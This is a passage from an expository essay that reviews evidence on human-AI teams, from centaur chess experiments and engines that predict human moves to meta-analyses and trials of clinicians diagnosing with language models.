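Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used simulated teams to test how much a good chooser could gain in practice. Maia, a neural network trained on human games to imitate people, stood in for the human. They used a version that plays like someone rated 1900. Its partner was a Leela network trained only on games against itself. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The opponent was Stockfish, limited to a shallow search.

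Shoresh and Loewenstein compared three kinds of manager:

- The expert manager was a separate, stronger version of Stockfish, which evaluated both moves and chose the one it liked better.
- The trained manager was a neural network that saw the position but not the two proposed moves. During training, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played the game out after each move, and used the results to teach the network which partner to trust.
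- The oracle could simulate the rest of the game. It tried both moves, let the better of the two partners continue against an exact model of the opponent, and chose the move that led to the better result.

Each team played both colours from 500 opening positions, for a total of 1,000 games. In the first test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and the opponent was Stockfish 11 searching one half-move deep.

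| Who chose the moves | Points per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with expert manager | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team with trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing between the partners at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so variety alone did not help. All the other managers did better than Maia alone. The trained manager's team was about 100 points stronger than Maia alone, by the Elo formula.

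The expert's score rose from 0.48 to only about 0.50 as the researchers increased its search from one half-move to 15. At that depth, it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent if it had played its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert did poorly because it evaluated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself. Maia and Leela had to follow up instead, and they might not find the moves that made the choice a good one. By contrast, the trained manager had learned from games that its own team had to finish.

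The trained manager scored about 0.04 points per game more than the best expert. If both scores vary by chance as much as is usual over 1,000 games, that lead is only about two standard errors, so it is less certain than either manager's lead over Maia.

Shoresh and Loewenstein examined which squares the trained manager's network gave the most weight. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and to pieces under attack, though it had not been given the rules for how pieces move. It gave no special weight to the moves that Maia or Leela would recommend. The manager had apparently learned which positions suited each partner rather than how to work out the best move.

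A person would find it hard to copy this knowledge. The manager chose Maia somewhat more often later in the game and when the opponent had fewer legal moves, but all 15 features the researchers measured had at most a small effect. A neural network that used only those features still scored 0.47. A simpler model that used a weighted sum of them learned to pick the same partner every time.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia at the same strength and gave it stronger and stronger partners, with stronger opponents to match. At the smallest of the three gaps in strength, both practical managers still improved on Leela alone, and the expert did better than the trained manager. At the two larger gaps, only the oracle improved on Leela, usually by choosing Leela and occasionally Maia. Most of what Maia could add came from a few moves, so it was hard for the other managers to tell when to choose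 it.

The oracle's score overstates how much of this gain is available to a real team. The oracle could simulate the actual opponent, so it could choose an objectively worse move because this version of Stockfish would answer it badly. It also had two chances at every disagreement to find a line that won. Even two partners with no special strengths could benefit from such foresight. Shoresh and Loewenstein didn't report an oracle score for two Leela networks, which would have shown how much of the gain came from Maia's human style.

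Neither partner used search, which makes the result even less applicable to Stockfish at full strength. According to Zahavy and colleagues, AlphaZero plays about 1,000 Elo points worse when it takes moves from its network without searching. A few moments of search would probably have removed many of the mistakes that Maia corrected. The experiment shows that a partner of similar strength can help a player that doesn't search, and that a practical manager can gain part of that benefit. No people took part, and the result gives little reason to expect a 1900-rated person to help a modern engine.

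*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar gap between possible and actual gains outside chess. On 3,957 safety-related judgments, the AI alone was right 65.3% of the time, while an oracle that chose between the AI and a committee of people would have been right 78.0% of the time. The practical methods tested did not consistently beat the AI alone.

### Why comparative advantage gives little protection

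The economic principle of comparative advantage is a reason to expect weaker partners to remain useful. Suppose a lawyer who earns $300 an hour types twice as fast as her assistant, whom she pays $30 an hour. If she spends an hour typing, she loses $300 in fees. The assistant would take two hours to do the same work, which would cost her $60. She should hire the assistant even though she is better at both jobs, because her hours are limited.

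A chess engine's time is much cheaper than the lawyer's. Once the engine is running, another move takes a little electricity and a few seconds or minutes of computing. A human who chooses the move frees that time, but the best use of it is analyzing the engine's other moves a little longer. Similarly, if the lawyer could hire an exact copy of herself for a few cents an hour, she would no longer need the assistant to type.

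Trade also works because the partners' output adds up. Every page the assistant produces, however slowly, adds to the total. In chess, the team plays only one move per turn, so a human move replaces an engine move. If a person chooses 10 of the 40 moves in a game, the team still plays 40 moves, and one of those 10 may lose the game.

Comparative advantage does more to preserve a role for the weaker human player when computing time is scarce. In the 2014 game between Günes and Fuller, a human who suggested the winning queen check would have saved the engines a search they barely had time for. But as computers become faster, fewer lines take too long to search, and a second engine can suggest lines for far less than a person's time costs.

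### One-sided errors and a moving boundary

The earlier invented example shows how a person can spoil more of the engine's choices than they improve, becoming the "asymmetric error channel" that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe. In the table, the better warning sign still appears in 60% of the cases where the human is right and 1% of those where the engine is right. Only the engine gets stronger, so the human is right in fewer of the 10,000 disagreements.

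| Human right | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Net | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 90 | +510 | 9 |
| 300 | 180 | 97 | +83 | 32 |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | −39 | 99 |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | −94 | 999 |

The number of good overrides falls towards zero, while the number of bad ones levels off at about 100. Once the human is right in fewer than about 164 of the 10,000 disagreements, overriding harms the team, even though the player's chess and the warning sign are as good as before. A player who noticed the change could stop overriding and bring the net loss back to zero. But it would be difficult to notice, because the loss in this example is fewer than 100 mistakes in 10,000 disagreements.

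Ciancarini and Pareschi use the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the line between tasks that a team does better than either partner alone and tasks that the stronger partner does at least as well alone. They expect the boundary to move with the partners' relative skill. It also depends on how the partners divide the work, how they interact, and who has the final say. 3-Hirn illustrates the last point, since Althöfer would probably have added less, or done harm, if he had been free to play any move he liked. Ciancarini and Pareschi offer the boundary and the error channel as interpretations of chess history and did not test either, but the arithmetic of overrides supports both.

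Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a similar boundary from a mathematical model. A person and an AI each know part of a common pool of information. The overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person makes one systematic mistake, which is to treat the AI's advice as independent evidence and so count the shared information twice. The result depends on the amount of overlap:

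- With low overlap, the AI's advice helps from the start, until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. A stronger one makes a useful partner, and a still stronger one does better alone.
- With high overlap, the team is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI becomes good enough to replace them.

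In all three cases, the AI eventually does better alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

Modern chess players' judgments probably overlap heavily with those of engines, because many players learned their openings and typical plans from engines. A player who learned from Stockfish that a certain pawn structure is good, and then sees Stockfish recommend it during a game, may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. Learning from engines could also make a player's occasional disagreements with them more informative, because those disagreements would have to come from something the player had not learned from the engine.

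Amin and colleagues conclude that people who learn to use an AI's advice well can delay the point at which the AI does better alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager learned something similar, but its gain still disappeared at the two larger gaps in strength, possibly because the training games contained too few positions in which the weaker partner's move was the one that mattered. Shoresh and Loewenstein do not solve the problem of finding those positions.

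## What is left for human judgment when the aim is not simply the strongest move?

An engine looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies. People sometimes want something different, such as a move that a particular opponent will probably answer badly, or an opening they can remember under pressure. They may then have good reason to reject the engine's first choice even when the engine has evaluated it correctly. But programs can now predict human moves and play for human mistakes, so pursuing a different aim doesn't necessarily require a person to choose the move.

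### Choosing a move for a particular opponent

Let v(m, r) be the expected score after move m and reply r. Minimax judges each move by its worst case, the lowest v(m, r) among all the replies. If the opponent plays each reply with probability q(r), the expected score of the move is instead

Σ q(r) × v(m, r)

added up over all the replies.

In an invented example, move A is worth 0.55 points whatever the opponent does. Move B is worth 0.45 if the opponent finds the one good reply and 0.75 otherwise. An engine prefers A. If the opponent finds the good reply with probability q, B is worth 0.75 − 0.30q, which exceeds 0.55 when q is below two-thirds. Against someone who would find the reply half the time, B is worth 0.60.

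In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) suggest that people choose differently from AlphaZero partly because it learned by playing against itself and so evaluates moves as if the replies will be perfect. People in a drawn position may complicate it in the hope that their opponent makes a mistake. When they are ahead, they often simplify, even if the simpler move is slightly weaker, to reduce the risk of making a mistake themselves.

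The best choice also depends on the state of the match. Suppose a safe opening wins 5% of games and draws 80%, for an average of 0.45 points, while a risky one wins 25% and draws 30%, for an average of 0.40. A player who must win the last game should choose the risky one. The world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, faced a similar situation in Geneva in December 2026, when he was two points behind his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov. According to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026), he chose the Modern Defence to create winning chances with Black. The game was full of errors, and Sindarov missed chances to win before it ended in a draw.

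### Preparing an opening

Players in ordinary tournaments can't consult an engine during the game. They work with engines beforehand, often helped by assistants called seconds, and then have to remember the analysis and play alone. Jon Speelman, an English grandmaster who was a second to two world championship challengers in the 1990s, writes in *Hand versus chip* (2025) that players tend to look past the engine's first choice to moves further down its list, which an opponent may have overlooked or dismissed. The move has to be playable, but it doesn't matter much if an engine can equalise against it. The opponent has to work out how to do so at the board, in limited time, while the player who prepared the move remembers the engine's analysis.

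The advantage lasts only until the opponent plays something the player hasn't studied. Speelman warns that a good evaluation is little help in a chaotic position if the opponent tries an unexpected move, even a bad one. He therefore advises players to direct the engine rather than follow it. Magnus Carlsen often avoids the memory problem by aiming for a playable position he can fight from. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) says that the players in the Geneva match prepare a huge number of lines, most of which never appear, and need to understand why the moves in their files are supposed to be good.

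The sixth game in Geneva shows what a surprise can achieve. Sindarov, playing Black, had just taken the lead, and observers expected him to protect it with the solid Petroff Defence. Instead, the game began 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 g6, the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, which some consider inferior at the highest level. It had last appeared in a world championship match almost 70 years earlier. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes what followed:

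- Gukesh chose one of the sharpest replies, 3.d4 and 4.Qxd4, and then a very rare move, 7.Bd2.
- After 10...f6 he thought for almost 24 minutes.
- On move 13 Sindarov gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, although he had a safer alternative. The sacrifice was sound.
- On move 16 Sindarov miscalculated and let Gukesh equalise. Both players could soon have repeated moves, but Sindarov played on.
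- Gukesh, very short of time, made mistakes on moves 21 and 23 and resigned on move 25.

The opening gave Gukesh difficult problems early and probably cost him time he needed later. But preparation alone did not decide the game. Gukesh's seventh move was also a surprise, and Sindarov's error on move 16 suggests he was working things out for himself by then. He may have found the sacrifice at the board as well.

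Preparation can also aim for a draw. Sindarov had become the challenger by drawing with Anish Giri in the 2026 Candidates Tournament. Lichess called him "excellently prepared". He traded one of his bishops early, got a strong central pawn in return, and defended a slightly worse position without much trouble.

### Programs that predict human moves

To choose a line for a human opponent, a player needs an engine's evaluations and an estimate of how the opponent will reply. A player's seconds have traditionally made that estimate from their knowledge of people, and the Maia networks can now supply some of it.

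The latest version, Maia-3, takes the current position, the previous seven and both players' ratings, and gives a probability for each move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained it on fast games from the website Lichess and tested it on 884,049 positions from other games there. The move it rated most likely matched the person's move 57.1% of the time. The figure was 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for the previous best program, Allie, which used a search and had more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3. No program could reach 100%, because people play different moves in the same position.

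Maia-3 predicted moves less accurately for the strongest players, who calculate more than it does. To help with this, Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added an engine. Maia-3 lists the 16 moves a person is most likely to play, and Stockfish evaluates each one. A small network then adjusts Maia's probabilities, for example by lowering that of a natural move that loses a piece. In Lichess blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, but it made almost no difference for players rated between 2500 and 2800. Accounts that belonged to engines or had broken the site's rules made up at least three-quarters of the data above 3000, so Carlson had to remove them.

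Matilda can also take each player's style into account, using 32 numbers to describe it, but this added only 0.2 percentage points in the blitz games above 3000. Earlier researchers had gained four or five points by retraining Maia on one player's games, but they needed at least 5,000 of them. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individuals with far less data, and according to the project's website, Maia Chess, 20 games are enough to imitate a player's style. *UniMaia* (2026) describes another program, which lets the user steer the predicted moves with written instructions.

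A program could combine these predictions with Stockfish's evaluations and rank opening lines by their expected score against an opponent of a given strength. This ranking would be less reliable for a world championship match. Maia-3's test left out the first ten moves of every game, and neither that test nor Carlson's used classical games, in which players have hours to think. A player's second may also have a better idea of what the opponent has studied recently, which past games cannot fully reveal.

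### Winning without a queen

Leela now has versions designed to beat people after starting without a piece, a handicap called odds. The engine's usual aim of finding the strongest move is almost useless in these games. If Leela starts without a rook, every move loses against perfect play, so it has to choose moves that people will find hard to answer.

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option a third of the time cannot be exploited, but also cannot exploit someone who plays rock too often. To do that, the player has to choose paper more often and accept some risk. Leela takes similar risks through a setting called contempt and networks trained for odds games. English grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that the best moves matter much less here than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to make its position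 even worse, for example by sacrificing more pawns.

The results against grandmasters are striking:

| Opponent | Missing from Leela's side | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s per move | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Various | 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
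| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports Lenderman's result, and its *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports Liang's. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who helps run the odds versions, reports Nakamura's matches in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela started without its queen.

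Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the public challenge in early 2026 that included Xiong's match. Leela started without its queen and its opponents without a knight. Several grandmasters and many International Masters tried to win more games than they lost, but only Xiong succeeded. Leela often closed the position so that its opponents couldn't see how to win without giving material back. It usually allowed a draw by repetition while it was still far behind, but a draw didn't help players who needed more wins than losses.

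People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), also the source for the top-50 results, describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook and the players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Kaufman calculated Leela's performance rating as 2321, compared with 2909 in the blitz games against top grandmasters. Players still had to be very accurate to win with an extra rook. Every winner had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, while some players lost with 90–92%. Kaufman estimates that at this speed Leela would be evenly matched without a rook against a player rated about 2400, or without a knight against one rated about 2600.

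These results are good evidence that a program can choose moves because people find them difficult, which was once a human speciality. The same setting is useful for preparation, and according to the Leela Chess Zero blog, Sadler has made videos showing how to use it for openings. But the odds games don't show that Leela can prepare a grandmaster better than a human second. Leela can handle the complications it creates because it chooses again after every reply, but a grandmaster who uses its suggestions has to handle them alone.

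### Moves that a weaker partner can follow up

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied how an engine should play when a weaker partner may have to continue. The weaker partner was Maia 1100, a version that imitates players in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. They used two kinds of team game:

- In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong or the weak partner would play it. The partners could not consult each other.
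- In hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chose a move with that type of piece.

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner. The first added a search to Maia, so that it looked ahead through moves a weak player might make. The second considered who might play the next two half-moves and chose the move with the best average result, using Leela to judge the positions. The third was a version of Leela retrained on team games. Each partner teamed up with Maia 1100 and played at least 1,000 games against a team of Maia 1100 and a small version of Leela.

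All three beat Leela's team in both games. The partner that looked two half-moves ahead scored about 66% in the tag-team game, and Maia with a search scored about 60% in hand and brain. Yet they were much weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, where the first scored 14% against it and the second less than 1%.

In the tag-team games, Hamade and colleagues used a strong engine to measure how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. The partner that looked ahead lost 1.37 percentage points per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its weak teammate lost only 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's teammate. The partner's advantage came from making the next move easier for its teammate or harder for the opposing team's weak player, which more than made up for the slightly larger losses on its own moves.

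Nakamura has described doing the same thing when he is the brain in hand and brain, often picking a worse move that suits his partner better. A player's second does something similar when rejecting a line that is excellent for Stockfish but too difficult for the player. Hamade and colleagues showed that a program can make this adjustment too, at least for a partner it can simulate, but they did not test it with people. Their result also isn't synergy in the sense used so far, because a rule forced the strong partner, Leela, to share the moves, and Leela would have done better playing every move itself.

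### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also follow up an engine's moves better if they learn the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and to teach them to grandmasters.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably depended on something AlphaZero had learned late in its training. For each one, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had rejected. At each step t, the network represents the position as a long list of numbers. Call this list z⁺(t) on the preferred line and z⁻(t) on a rejected one. A concept is a list of weights, v, such that

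v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The preferred line therefore always contains at least as much of the concept as the rejected one. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that fit, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, which sets most of the weights to zero and keeps the concept simple.

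Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

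The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from the network's representations of human games and another from its representations of AlphaZero's games. They compared equal numbers of patterns from each set, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately however many they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates. A concept that passed was unusual in their sample of human games, though some grandmasters may have known it.

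In one example, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5 so that Black attacks it with a pawn, then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice a queen several moves later.

The four grandmasters were Gukesh, Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's main lines for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and tried a new set on the same concepts. The researchers did not reveal which grandmaster got which score.

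| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with an average of 0.85 would give a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant, but less certain than the paper implies.

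It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out, but the researchers made that comparison only for the program they trained.

Even if the whole improvement was real, it would be evidence of better human play, not of synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn about confusing the two in chess research generally. The study measured P(H), the human's performance alone, before and after training. AlphaZero's score on the puzzles was 100% by definition, because its moves were the answers, so a team of a grandmaster and AlphaZero could have equalled that score but not beaten it. This kind of training might even make a person less useful for correcting the engine, because it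 brings their judgment closer to the engine's.

### Building and testing engines

People still influence an engine's moves by designing it. Chess networks based on the transformer, the design behind language models, must represent how squares relate to each other. An earlier network treated the board as a single line of squares, which put opposite corners at the two ends even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. Monroe and colleagues designed a network that adjusts the links between squares to suit the position, for example when locked pawns make distant squares matter less to each other. The design, which they also used for Maia-3, made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and helped it finish ahead of Stockfish in some major engine tournaments.

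This uses human knowledge of chess differently from Stockfish's old handwritten formula. The designers gave the network a structure suited to the way pieces move and let it learn the rest, including which positions were good.

Such an idea has to be tested in games, and people have to choose the conditions, including the openings. The most useful openings are on the border between a win and a draw, as in the ICCF's trial of unbalanced openings. A program can do much of the sorting, because Stockfish evaluates such positions at about +1.0.

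The odds versions of Leela needed similar human work. Kaufman updates their opening book, decides which network each version uses, and tunes the settings, while several other people write the programs and train the networks. He doesn't say whether any of them use AI to write code. AI should be well suited to engine development, because a match between the old and new versions shows whether a change helped.

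## Does the centaur analogy hold outside chess?

The centaur analogy uses chess to predict how well people and AI will work together elsewhere. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person working with a chess engine plays better than the engine alone.
2. The team is stronger because people and engines are good at different things.
3. People and AI are also good at different things in other kinds of work, and will remain so.
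4. Therefore, human–AI teams will do better than AI alone in other kinds of work.

The first premise was probably true in 2005, but no good evidence supports it today. The argument depends most on the third premise, because a team benefits from its members' different strengths only as long as those strengths last.

### Who used the analogy

Kasparov took ZackS's win in the 2005 freestyle tournament as evidence that a good process for working with machines could matter more than human talent or computing power. In *Average Is Over* (2013), Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a preview of the job market, predicting that people who worked well with intelligent machines would prosper while others fell behind. That prediction depends on synergy, since an employer has little reason to pay someone to work with a machine that does just as well alone. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made a similar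 argument in *The Second Machine Age* (2014), using freestyle chess as an example of how workers could race with machines instead of against them.

In *How To Become A Centaur*, Case (2018) argues that grandmasters are good at long-term strategy and engines at looking ahead, so together they beat either alone. Case then considers whether AI might catch up on the human strengths, and finds some hope that it won't in the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, so every kind of intelligence has to specialise.

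But the theorem averages over every possible problem, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. It still allows a program to be better than people at all the problems people care about, as Stockfish already is at chess.

Some writers still rely on the first premise as if chess had not changed since 2005. KevinMD's *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025) describes teams of grandmasters and engines as the strongest players "in chess today" and predicts that medicine will follow.

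### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous writer Gwern attacked the analogy in a 2018 Reddit comment, reposted on LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). Gwern thought it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human became a "net liability". Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" in chess, and would have been shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue, while in Go it lasted a year at best. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol in 2016 after misjudging a position, so a champion might still have helped it then. Gwern thought that by the time it played Ke Jie in 2017, a human partner would only have made it worse. Gwern called it irresponsible of Cowen and Kasparov to encourage complacency about technological unemployment.

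A decade is a reasonable estimate for freestyle chess, although the 2017 results were too close to show that human players had begun to weaken their teams. In correspondence chess, Edwards was still finding winning moves that engines had missed in 2017.

A LessWrong user, norswap, replied that one can't easily generalise from games with full information and a limited set of options to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from such games when they liked the result, and added that Cowen no longer brought the subject up. (Cowen did return to it in 2024, but to say that programs had taken over the human's job of choosing between engines.)

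Gwern's answer is a fair criticism of the optimists, but it doesn't refute norswap. If chess is too unlike other work to support optimism about human–AI teams, it can't support pessimism about them either, so both sides need evidence from other kinds of work.

### Teams against their better member

Many experiments don't test the AI alone, so they can measure whether a human-AI team beats people alone (augmentation) but not whether it beats both people alone and AI alone (synergy). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and teams. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and supplied 370 comparisons.

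The researchers found that, on average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than their better member alone by 0.23. Both figures are values of Hedges' g, which includes a correction for small samples.

| Comparisons included | Team against its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
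| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in centaur chess. The result therefore depended on whether people could tell when to override the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

One of the experiments shows the split by using the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either the people or the AI alone.

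A rough calculation shows why, assuming that the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's. With the hotel reviews, only the person would be right in 15% of cases (0.55 × 0.27), and only the AI in 33% (0.45 × 0.73). In disagreements where one of the two was right, the person would therefore be right 31% of the time, compared with 61% for the birds. By the override condition, people had good reason to follow their own judgment about birds but needed a reliable warning sign before overriding the AI on reviews. Someone who always knew which judgment to trust could have scored 88% on the reviews.

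Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teams did better at creating content because such work often has an inventive part that suits a person and a routine part that suits AI. Leslie objects in *Why I Don’t Believe In Centaurs* (2026) that this division doesn't work for writing, because people do much of their thinking while they write. The data can't settle the matter, because the average for creative tasks came from only 34 comparisons, and only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance.

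Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The researchers also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, and a team might help most with those. Most of the experiments used AI systems much simpler than today's language models, so *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns against assuming that the results apply to these newer models.

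Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) address this last problem in *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Across 420 papers, teams did better than people alone by 0.53. Fewer than one in ten comparisons included the AI alone. In those, teams still did worse on average than their better member, by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments.

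Teams that divided the work did better in the newer analysis, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments because other differences between the studies could explain it. Dividing the work also has risks. In KQED's *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)*, Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, discusses how a brilliant AI partner can leave people with tasks they cannot finish. This happened in the tag-team games, where the weak teammate could not follow up Leela's moves.

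### Diagnosing patients

Some of the best recent experiments comparing humans alone, AI alone and the two together are in medicine. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Clinicians without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for clinicians with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

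The clinicians with AI answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. In 178 cases, their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but they corrected only 85. Only one of their 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. They made many more errors by keeping their own diagnoses than by trusting the AI too much, much like a centaur overriding good engine moves.

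*From Tool to Teammate* describes a more elaborate way of combining opinions. The AI and each of 70 clinicians diagnosed a case separately, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 82–85% this way and 75% with their usual resources, while the AI alone scored 90%. The gap between the teams and the AI was small enough to be chance, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse, but there is no sign that they improved them.

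Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that adding even one physician's diagnoses to a language model's generally made the result more accurate, although four of the five models tested were better than the average physician. The study used 2,133 written cases. Physicians had supplied about 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses, each model supplied one list per case, and a formula merged the lists. The physicians helped because they made different mistakes from the models. When a model missed the correct diagnosis entirely, an individual physician still listed it 30–38% of the time.

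The formula weights each source by its accuracy on other cases, divides that weight by a diagnosis's position on the source's list, and adds the results. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a physician 0.7. The model puts pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the physician lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 1, and the clot scores 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The weaker partner would lose if only first choices counted, but it can move the stronger partner's second choice into first place. Althöfer had a similar role in 3-Hirn, where he chose between the programs' moves.

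This is good evidence that a weaker partner can help outside chess. But the models were from 2023 and early 2024, and a stronger model would leave fewer errors for physicians to correct. Also, no physician had the final say, so the study supports combining human and machine opinions but gives no evidence for letting the human override the machine.

The evidence from clinical work with language models is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies published by June 2025. In the studies that also tested AI alone, human–AI teams did not always outperform it.

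Even so, the chess analogy has entered the debate over whether doctors should supervise AI. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct it will probably make care worse.

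*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites the 2024 meta-analysis and says that engines alone had surpassed the best human–engine chess teams by 2017. But the 2017 tournament was too close to show this. The essay acknowledges that most of its medical evidence comes from simulated cases. Vinod Khosla, a co-author, has investments in OpenAI and in a health company that uses AI.

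The American Medical Association disagrees with Emanuel. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The trials by Bentegeac and colleagues, among others, support Emanuel's view for written cases, but nobody has shown that the same holds in a hospital.

### Ordering stock and writing software

Language models and human forecasters are about equally good at forecasting, according to research that Byun and Wilder cite. That makes forecasting seem a promising field for human-AI teams, but the two tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of combining them.

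*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared people alone, a language model alone, and a team of both at ordering stock under uncertain demand. All three conditions used recommendations from a standard algorithm. In the team condition, the model received the recommendation first, and a person then made the decision with the model's help. The team scored 0.534, about 10% above the 0.484 for the better of the other two.

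The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance differences between participants. However, everyone faced the same three scenarios, and the statistical test did not account for variation between scenarios, so the team's advantage might be smaller or absent under other patterns of demand.

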